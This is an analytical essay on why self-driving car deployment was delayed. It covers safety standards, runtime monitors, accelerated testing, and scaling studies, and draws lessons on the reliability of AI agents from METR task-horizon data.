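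Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are transparent about safety. Her view that society would accept such a death is still a guess, but Cruise's experience fits her point about transparency, since withholding information did the company great damage.

### Rival explanations

**The pandemic and higher interest rates came too late to explain the first missed dates.** Google's five-year deadline passed in 2017, Musk's earliest deadlines passed before 2020, and Cruise abandoned its planned 2019 launch that July. The pandemic caused later delays. Ford postponed its planned service from 2021 to 2022, citing the pandemic as one reason.

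Higher interest rates reduced the value of profits that lay far in the future. A profit of $X$ in $n$ years is worth

$$\frac{X}{(1+r)^n}$$

today, where $r$ is the annual return that investors require. At 2%, a profit of $1 billion in ten years is worth $820 million now. At 7%, it is worth $508 million. The US central bank raised its rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, and Argo AI closed during that period. This helps explain why some owners gave up when they did. But Alphabet faced the same rates and kept paying for Waymo, and General Motors funded Cruise's expansion through most of them.

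Unit cost is a stronger explanation for slow growth. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. If a share $e$ of the miles is empty and each mile costs $c$, each passenger mile costs $c/(1-e)$, which is $2c$ when $e$ is one half. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) reports that Barra also stressed the capital needed to deploy and maintain a fleet. But cost can't explain why companies kept safety drivers for so long. A robotaxi with a paid driver costs more than an ordinary taxi, so a company that trusted its software would have had a strong financial reason to remove the driver.

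Regulation caused some delays in California, including the suspension of Cruise and the freeway ban. But it doesn't explain slow deployment in Arizona and Texas, which welcomed driverless cars with few requirements. If permits had been the main obstacle, companies would have built large fleets there first. Waymo has operated a public driverless service in the Phoenix area since 2020, yet it had only somewhat more than 500 cars there in September 2026. Musk regularly named regulatory approval as the uncertain part of his forecasts, but Tesla's software still needed supervision when the dates he forecast had passed.

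The remaining explanation is that driving is difficult. Cruise said in 2019 that it needed more validation, and Dolgov calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". This explanation fits the early missed dates best. Much of the difficulty came from rare inputs, since the cars could handle most ordinary driving long before 2019. But some of it came from common situations that the cars handled badly, such as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

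### Which delays a failure caused

The claim that failures of learned components on rare inputs slowed deployment has several parts. A failure must have led to the delay, a learned component must have contributed to the failure, and the input must have been rare. The service must also have been likely to grow sooner otherwise. Few cases satisfy all of these conditions:

| Delay | Did a failure on the road lead to it? | Learned component involved? | Rare input? |
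|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's missed launch, 2019 | No, Cruise wanted more testing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uber's halt, 2018 | Yes | Probably, along with hand-written rules | No |
| Sale of Uber's unit, 2020 | Indirectly at most | | |
| Cruise's suspension, 2023 | Yes, along with its conduct towards regulators | Yes in prediction, unclear in the pullover | The exact sequence was |
| End of Cruise's funding, 2024 | Partly | | |
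| Closure of Argo AI and Apple's project | No | | |
| Waymo's freeway halts, 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Per mile, but not for the fleet |
| Waymo's pause in San Antonio, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Uncommon but foreseeable |
| Tesla's missed forecasts | No single failure | | |

The evidence that failures delayed deployment is strongest for the suspensions and pauses, where a regulator or the company acted within days or weeks and cited the failure. It is weaker for the closures, which involved large sums and took more than a year. Whether the input was rare is usually the most doubtful part of the claim.

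Even where a failure clearly slowed deployment, human decisions partly determined how long the delay lasted. Cruise could have told the DMV on the first day that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo could have kept its cars off freeways until it had a fix that worked. Customers would then have waited longer in the summer, but the state might not have imposed a ban.

The table also leaves out delays that prevented failures. When a company keeps a safety driver for another year because its engineers expect the software to mishandle something, no crash occurs and no regulator issues an order. Waymo's year of employee-only freeway rides was at least partly a delay of this kind. It may well have lasted longer than all of Waymo's freeway halts so far combined. No public document shows how much of that year the company spent on rare situations.

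Caution doesn't guarantee success, even when engineers know what to look for. Before Waymo launched on freeways, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, told Baron that construction and police activity can be different there. A year later, the DMV banned the cars, citing a construction zone and a police operation.

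## How the failures changed research and safety standards

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo prioritized staying stopped over clearing the way after its school bus violations. Both companies attributed these changes to the failures. Research programmes and safety standards usually have a weaker connection to such failures, and some predate the Tempe crash.

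### Assurance for software that learns

Assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Assured Autonomy on 16 August 2017. DARPA (2017) justified the programme by citing a 2016 Defense Science Board report that had stressed trust in autonomous systems, and by arguing that proving safety by counting accidents per mile would take millions of trials, possibly over decades. The Tempe crash happened seven months after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the programme.

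The programme centres on learning-enabled components, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as components whose behaviour depends on knowledge acquired and updated through learning. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, training data can't cover every case, yet someone still has to know that the system works safely. Older methods also rely on a system not changing once it is in use. DARPA therefore wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers approve a system provisionally and keep re-evaluating it as it and its surroundings change.

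Waymo's school bus defect shows why it might help to reassess a system's safety when its software changes. The rules about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until a new release changed the predictions they relied on, so an approval from before the release was out of date. But the idea was slow to become practice, and DARPA (2020) still described formal safety assurances as lagging behind the technology.

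The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. The newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the design is inadequate or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. The Williston crash fits this description, because Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. So does the Cruise dragging, in which Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault.

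ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing should turn unknown hazards into known ones, which engineers then remove by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain. Finally, the developer has to argue that the remaining unknown hazards are acceptably few, which is very hard if rare situations together account for much of the risk. ISO published a preliminary version in January 2019, ten months after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, and the full standard in 2022. Drafting had started before the crash.

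UL, a US safety-testing organisation, published the standard UL 4600 in April 2020. It asks the developer for a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, and lists topics that the argument must address. It doesn't set a pass mark or require a particular road test. For example, a company that claims its cars stop for school buses might support the claim with simulations and track tests, then monitor the number of illegal passes per thousand buses in service. If that number exceeds the limit in the safety case, the claim is false and the company has to revise the case, even if its injury rate is low.

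The company that wants to deploy a self-driving car usually writes its safety case, and even a well-organised case can omit a hazard that later hurts somebody. UL 4600 therefore also requires an independent assessment. The standard's publication date would fit a response to the Tempe crash, but Koopman, who led the drafting, had worked on the problem for decades, so the date alone is weak evidence that the crash led to the standard.

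ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI inside road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, the evaluation of the trained model and monitoring after release. The Cruise crash probably did not prompt it, because the crash happened only 14 months earlier, which is little time to draft an international document from scratch.

NHTSA's order on crash reporting is more closely connected to road failures, though not to one in particular. The agency issued it in June 2021, about six weeks before opening its second Autopilot investigation, and applied it to both driver assistance and automated driving systems. The order supplied data that outside researchers such as Teoh and colleagues used. The reports can still be incomplete, as when Cruise's first two omitted the dragging.

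### The international rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service, store safety-relevant data and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This aim is sensible but hard to check with crash statistics, because nobody knows how often competent drivers crash.

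In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, justified the global rules by citing failed predictions and fragmented national approaches. Those reasons concern delay and trade more than any particular crash.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved car in all of them. The United States, Canada and China joined only through the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that Guichard expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM gave a date about a month after adoption. The two dates may apply to different treaties.

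China has also drafted a mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval in June 2026 (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). The draft includes user training to prevent misuse and excessive trust. Investigators had found both problems in the Tesla crashes, though the article doesn't attribute the provision to those crashes.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the driving software while the car is moving. One example is the safety guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added to TransFuser v6. Its collision rule works as follows:

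1. The guard draws a corridor around the planned path and ignores objects outside it, such as cars parked at the kerb.
2. It looks for obstacles in the corridor with two methods. One combines camera detections with radar, and the other uses radar alone, which can register a solid object that the network can't name.
3. It calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop.
4. If the planner's command is unsafe, the guard substitutes the closest command that its rules allow.

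For a stationary obstacle, with $a$ for the braking rate and $d$ for the distance left after a safety margin, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

With 20 metres left and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car can stop in time from at most 14.1 metres per second, or about 32 miles per hour. At 35 miles per hour, the guard would brake regardless of the planner's output.

In the Tempe crash, such a guard would probably have braked late but still stopped the car in time. Its rule for pedestrians about to cross would not have applied, because Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Its collision rule would have applied once she entered the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact. The car then had 28 metres in which to stop and needed about 21 with full braking, plus a few for the brakes to respond.

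A monitor fails when it has the same blind spot as the software it checks. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous plan once per 10,000 miles and a monitor misses 1% of these plans. If the misses are independent of the planner's errors, one plan gets through per million miles. Now suppose that a fifth of the dangerous plans arise because the sensors never registered the obstacle, so the monitor can't detect it either. The overall share of misses becomes

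$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.208$$

and one dangerous plan gets through about every 48,000 miles. Independent sensors may therefore be worth more than a cleverer rule.

The guard also fails when no safe command is available. In one test, the planner steered into the oncoming lane and the guard could only stop the car there. In the simulator the stop caused some delay, but on a real road an oncoming driver might hit the stopped car.

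Another type of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. It may measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, or run several networks and check whether their outputs differ. If the distance or difference exceeds a threshold, the car slows down or requests assistance. Such a detector could help with an overturned lorry, but it may react just as strongly to a strange advertisement beside the road. It would also have missed several failures described earlier. Alpamayo ran into stationary cars, which are among the most familiar objects in traffic, and Waymo's car in San Antonio had already detected the flood.

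### Remote assistance

When a car detects that it needs remote assistance, it slows or stops and sends camera images and a question to a helper. The helper answers or suggests a path, but the car's software should still reject advice that would lead to a collision.

Remote assistance works best when the car can wait safely. Cruise's staff connected quickly, within five seconds of the 2023 impact, but a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 67 metres in that time, and remote staff can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

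Several steps must succeed. If the car asks for help in 90% of the situations that require it, the answer arrives in time in 95% of those cases, and the helper is right 99% of the time, the system resolves

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 85\%$$

of them. In this invented example, the largest loss comes from the car not asking, so hiring better helpers would change little. Real failures have occurred at each step. Cruise's car started moving without waiting for advice, Waymo's helpers fell behind during the San Francisco outage, and a helper in Michigan wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus.

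The wrong answer about the school bus also shows a weakness of narrow questions, since one mistaken "no" removed the reason for the car to wait. A cautious design might require a second confirmation when the car's sensor data conflicts with the helper's answer, though this would make stops longer.

### Finding rare scenes and generating new ones

The most direct way to train a model for rare situations is to find more examples of them. A company can search its fleet's recordings for hard braking, near misses or unusual objects, have people label the results, and train on them more often than they occur in traffic. Waymo used such a search to build its WOD-E2E benchmark. A search finds only events that the cars recorded and that someone thought to look for. Even serious events can be hard to find, as Tesla's trouble identifying its own crashes in poor visibility shows.

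Simulation can produce situations that no car has recorded. In a traditional simulator, engineers build the road and write rules for the traffic. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what happens next, often as video, given the car's actions. A developer can start from an ordinary street and ask for a version with snow or a fallen tree. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 world model from the London company Wayve learned from 4,700 hours of driving, and that larger versions with more computing power produced better video.

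However, a world model has the same shortage of dangerous examples as the planner it is supposed to help, so it may generate a convincing video of a skid on ice but get the stopping distance wrong. Zhang and colleagues list three limits of training in simulators and world models: differences from reality, the cost of building environments, and visual errors in reconstructed scenes.

### How accelerated testing works

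Generated scenes can show that a car fails, but not how often it would fail in traffic. If testers make all the other drivers reckless, the simulated crash rate doesn't by itself measure the rate on real roads. Importance sampling, an older statistical method, solves this by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then giving each resulting crash less weight.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes very hard in one of 10,000 natural test drives. The car under test crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per 100,000 drives. A tester who doesn't know this rate can estimate it in two ways:

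| | Natural traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hard braking | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Test drives | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Hard-braking events | 500 | 500 |
| Crashes | 50 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The weight is the event's natural probability divided by its probability in the test, here 0.0001/0.5. Without this correction, the estimated crash rate from the accelerated test would be 5%. After weighting, 1,000 test drives give about as much information as 5 million drives under natural conditions.

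In general, if $P(x)$ is the probability of a whole test drive $x$ in natural traffic, $q(x)$ its probability in the accelerated test, and $A(x)$ equals 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate from $n$ drives is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Real traffic is harder because a crash may depend on many vehicles making many decisions. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, showed how to choose the dangerous moments automatically:

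1. They built a traffic simulation from recorded driving, so that other vehicles brake and change lanes about as often as real ones do.
2. At each moment, the program estimates how likely the car under test is to crash within roughly the next second. At most moments there is no appreciable danger.
3. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The other vehicles continue to behave naturally.
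4. The program records how much more or less likely each move was than in natural traffic. It multiplies these ratios to obtain the weight of the whole drive.

The network that controls the hostile moves is hard to train because nearly all of its experience contains no danger, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues deleted the non-critical moments and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In one training task, this removed 99.3% of all time steps, and an ordinary version that kept those steps learned nothing useful.

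On a simulated two-lane motorway, the natural simulation needed 190 million drives of 400 metres, or roughly 47 million miles, to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The accelerated test needed 91,000 drives on average, or about 23,000 miles. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated test, but it reduced the driving needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because crashes with very unequal weights give a less precise estimate than the same number with equal weights.

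Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car's software perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, whereas the natural method would need more than 20 million drives on each.

The method requires every event that can cause a crash in natural traffic to be possible in the accelerated test too. If the simulation contains no overturned lorries, the estimate leaves out every crash they would cause, however many drives the tester runs. Feng and colleagues varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and they name weather as a possible extension. Their result is unbiased relative to that simulation, but it may not be accurate for real roads.

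An accelerated test can also mislead if it emphasises the wrong events. Suppose another manoeuvre always causes a crash and occurs in one of 10,000 natural drives, but the test makes it 100 times rarer. In 1,000 test drives it will almost certainly not appear, and the tester will underestimate the risk. If it does appear, that one crash gets a weight of 100 and raises the estimated crash rate by ten percentage points. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore calls the choice of test distribution the critical part of the method and describes ways to cover every main group of dangerous situations.

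Which dangerous situations to test depends partly on the car. Testers usually select them using a stand-in model of the car, because running the real software many times is expensive. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture to match the car under test. If each software release changes how a car fails, the company would need to readjust the mixture each time.

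Feng and colleagues wrote that slow, expensive testing was holding back deployment, and they cited the RAND mileage calculation. Their motive was therefore the general problem of rare failures. Part of their case is weaker because they compared human crashes with self-driving disengagements, which measure different things.

### Waymo's study of larger models and more data

Developers might also hope that a large enough model, trained on enough driving, will handle rare situations without a special method for each. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested how far performance improves with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models, the largest of which had about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each model used five seconds of movement to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

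The prediction error, or loss, fell steadily as the training used more computing power $C$. The best fit was a power law with a constant:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

Here $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as $C$ grows, while $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing power doesn't remove. According to the fitted rule, ten times as much computing power is best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which is useful because cars have to run the model on their own hardware.

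Larger models also failed less often in closed-loop tests, which was more surprising because Dauner and colleagues had found that open-loop and closed-loop scores are misaligned. Baniodeh and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to study design, since earlier studies compared planners with different designs, whereas Waymo's team changed only the scale of one design. Lower prediction error may well indicate better driving within one family of models, even if comparing prediction errors is a poor way to choose between families.

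The study's count of failures is a poor measure of safety. A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver. The number of failures could therefore fall because the model matched the human driver's distance more closely, even if the number of collisions stayed the same. The models also received lists of objects and road lines as input, so the study didn't test whether scale helps a camera system recognise a strange object.

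Power laws also have diminishing returns. If each doubling of computing power cut failures by 10%, halving them would take about 95 times as much computing power. A floor on the failure rate would make this worse. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor in their results comes from limited data, overlapping examples and simple inputs, in which case better data could lower it. They say ordinary driving, such as going straight, dominates the data, and ask whether sampling harder scenes would let a model learn more from fewer examples. They also discuss an earlier study by Zheng and others, which found significant gains from adding more rare situations.

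Recordings of other road users are a cheaper source of examples. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on vehicles and people that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on the Waymo car itself. Ten observed miles had the same training value as two to three miles driven by Waymo's own drivers. But Waymo's sensors made all the recordings, in places where Waymo drove, so observed miles from other recordings could be less useful.

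### The move to end-to-end and vision-language models

Several developers have shifted more of the driving to large learned models. Wayve has relied on end-to-end learning since its founding in 2017, before the Tempe crash. Tesla made the change in early 2024, when, according to its release notes, one network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Waymo built EMMA and later added a vision-language model to its commercial system. NVIDIA developed Alpamayo, and the 2025 report on its first version has "long tail" in its title.

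Handling rare situations is therefore one of the reasons companies give for using these models. A vision-language model is trained on text and images from far beyond the road, so it might recognize a burning vehicle or a marching band without a driving example. But the success of language models and the wish to avoid writing new rules for each city explain when companies adopted these models better than any crash does. Apart from Wayve, which started early, the companies adopted them after they had succeeded elsewhere, and at different intervals after their own failures.

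### Learned planners and explicit checks

The case for larger learned models is strongest where hand-written rules have caused harm. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that suppressed braking, and nobody can write a rule for every way people use a road. A learned model can combine many weak clues, such as a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars, and may slow the car before any single rule would apply. The scaling results suggest that this ability improves fairly predictably with scale, on average.

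Critics answer that average performance doesn't guarantee safety in a particular case. A planner can calculate stopping distance from speed and braking force, so it doesn't need to learn it from millions of examples. Explicit checks also leave a record of which rule changed a command, which helps investigators and regulators. In describing its programme, DARPA argued more generally that common machine learning methods lack the mathematics to guarantee correct behaviour.

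Several papers from 2026 combine the two by using rules to correct a learned planner. Zhang and colleagues apply them during training, when the planner receives a penalty for coming too near one of the unsafe paths that they found close to the human driver's. If $a$ is the distance between the bad path and the human one, and $d$ the distance between the bad path and the planner's, the penalty is

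$$\max(0,\;0.9a-d)$$

If a bad path is 0.8 metres from the human one, the planner is penalised only when it comes within 0.72 metres of the bad path, so copying the human exactly is not penalised. The safety check that identified the unsafe paths does not run while the car is driving. This saves computing time but leaves nothing to reject a bad plan in an unfamiliar scene, which may be one reason the planner did not improve on HUGSIM's hard scenes.

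Sural and Rajkumar apply safety rules both during and after training. Their planner, DriveSafer, varies the direction, speed and position of its preferred path slightly, then selects the safest version using a map and the predicted movements of other road users. The method mainly helped keep the car on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in catastrophic plans, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The method also needs an accurate map, which Cruise's car did not have when it pulled over.

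Patiño Idarraga and colleagues leave the learned planner unchanged and add a guard that corrects its commands. Their introduction cites the Cruise crash as an example of how one mishandled encounter can stall a whole programme. This links their research to a road failure, though they might have done the work anyway. The guard reduced collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects, and it reduced collisions with vehicles from 4.7% of altered routes to 3.3%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. The unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the researchers' own runs, so some of the difference could reflect the setup.

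All three results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how much an explicit check reduces injuries. But simple rules still caught errors that strong planners made, which suggests that learned planners still need such checks. Rules seem best suited to hazards that engineers can define in physical terms and measure with a separate sensor. Judging whether a child might run into the road is a better task for a learned model. Waymo's cars use both, but the company publishes no crash rate for the learned planner without its validation layer, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

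### What robustness research took from driving

Robustness research, a part of AI safety, studies whether a model still works when its inputs change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, already listed this problem, called distribution shift, among its five, so the field did not start with the fatal crashes. Driving mostly gave it clear examples and demanding tests.

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network to steer a van by copying a human driver. Good drivers rarely leave the lane, so the network saw few examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau added shifted camera images, paired with corrected steering, to teach it. The same problem can affect any model that learns from an expert's examples and then has to continue from its own mistakes, including a language model that builds on an error in its own text.

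Street scenes later became a standard test for detectors in fog, snow and darkness, and altered stop signs became a well-known example of an adversarial attack. Michaelis and colleagues took their 15 types of image damage from earlier work on classifying photographs, so the idea of testing on damaged images came from that work, and driving gave it a serious application.

Accelerated testing may be the most useful method for other fields to adopt, and Feng and colleagues expect it to help with medical robots and aircraft. It works only where testers can estimate how often each situation occurs naturally, because the method uses those frequencies to weight its results. Traffic recordings provide such estimates for lane changes and hard braking, but deliberate misuse of an AI system has no stable natural frequency, since attackers repeat whatever works.

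## What the history has been taken to show about AI in general

Writers on AI often use self-driving cars as a precedent for how quickly AI will spread through other kinds of work. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Impressive driving demonstrations came early.
2. Dependable driverless service came many years later.
3. Other uses of AI share the features that caused the gap.
4. Those uses will therefore spread slowly too.

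The first two statements are true, but the length of the gap depends on the starting point. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself in 1986 and a perfect ride he had in a Waymo car around 2014. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, 34 years after the truck but only about six after the ride. Karpathy thinks the gap still hasn't closed, because most people still need a driving licence.

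### What different authors take from driving

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A better self-driving car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve it again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

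Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap". They see the same gap in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They accept that booking travel is far less dangerous than driving, but they think errors are still too serious for agents to learn freely by trial and error.

Their argument also draws on evidence from outside driving. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That shortcut works on old records, much as copying the car's recent speed works on recorded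 drives.

Karpathy thinks each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He says the team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there. He expects the same "march of nines" in software that handles personal data, where one mistake could expose millions of people's records. In October 2025 he estimated that AI agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee, and admitted that the figure was partly intuition.

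In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that AI models need constant maintenance and that a stopped car can disrupt a whole city. She also argues that programmers' errors replace drivers' errors, that AI fails in unpredictable ways, and that statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. For example, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data.

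Cummings wants regulators to set limits before harm occurs, but she opposes a ban or a pause. Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human-driven ones, but the later IIHS study did not find a higher rate for Waymo.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several companies, published predictions with specific dates on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* (Brooks, 2023) explains that he doubted self-driving cars because of edge cases and unexpected consequences. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts by industry executives. Eighteen had come due, and none had come true. Brooks thinks people wrongly assume that large-scale deployment moves as fast as research or publicity.

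### The arithmetic of nines

Reliability matters more in long tasks because errors accumulate. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the whole task, the chance of success is $p^n$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
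| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. He measured a task by the time a person would need for it and assumed that the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of that time. If $T_{50}$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, the length it completes with probability $q$ is

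$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent with a $T_{50}$ of five hours would complete 97-minute tasks 80% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks about four minutes long, and to succeed 99.9% of the time, it would need tasks 26 seconds long.

Needing several more nines doesn't by itself mean a delay of decades. By the same formula, if $T_{50}$ doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, agents gain a nine about every 23 months, close to Karpathy's rough pace at Tesla of one every 20 to 30 months. If $T_{50}$ doubled every four months, a nine would take only 13 months.

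An agent can also do better than the formula predicts if it catches its own mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent detects and redoes 90% of its failed steps, its reliability per step rises to about 99.9%. Its success rate on a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 90%.

An AI agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so repeating the whole task helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in seven attempts 99% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been.

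### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR's measurements of AI agents give a current comparison with driving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) is four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time (their 50% horizon). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons have since grown fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, although the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours and METR had changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

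Like self-driving systems, AI agents can often do a task long before they can do it dependably. An 80% success rate is below even one "nine" of reliability (90%), while Waymo's cars complete more than 99.9999% of their miles without an injury crash. METR has too few tasks to measure even 95% success with confidence, so its data can't show how long agents would take to reach the reliability that driving needs.

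METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Hamilton (2026) objects that this curve forces the error rate towards zero on very short tasks, which hides a minimum rate of random errors. The tasks are also easier to score than most real work, since a program can check the result. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

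Under Ord's constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, longer than METR found. Differences between tasks could explain this. For example, if an agent gets through an hour of work 90% of the time on half of all tasks but only 10% of the time on the other half, its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 50%. To average 80%, the tasks must be about 12 minutes long, a fifth of that length. On two-hour tasks, the average success rate is 41%, instead of the 25% that a single constant failure rate would give.

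In this example the average makes the agent seem less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although the failure rate within each task is constant. Hamilton fitted a falling rate to METR's data, and in response Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Zhao then proved that a curve with a gap this wide is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in business use, reports a rising rate. Any estimate of how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability is therefore very uncertain.

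### How far other work resembles driving

The claim that other uses of AI share driving's difficulties is true of some work and false of much else:

| | Driving | Drafting text or code | Agent acting on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the result before it takes effect? | Rarely | Usually | Only if the company requires approval |
| Can someone undo an error? | Often not | Yes | Sometimes not |
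| Time to respond | Often under a second | Minutes or more | Varies |
| Likely cost of an undetected error | Injury or death | Varies with the use | Lost data or money, or physical harm |
| Where the model runs | On the car's computer | Usually in a data centre | Usually in a data centre |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warns against generalising from driving in *Self driving car bets* (2023). In 2016 he bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He lost, but points out that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people, because most minutes are easy and the main task is to avoid mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and think before they release anything.

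Christiano accepts part of the analogy. He thinks the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. Even so, he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. He also disputes that everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars. The executives on Brooks's list were too optimistic, but most people Christiano talked to thought even odds were too high, and the three who worked on such cars thought his bet was crazy.

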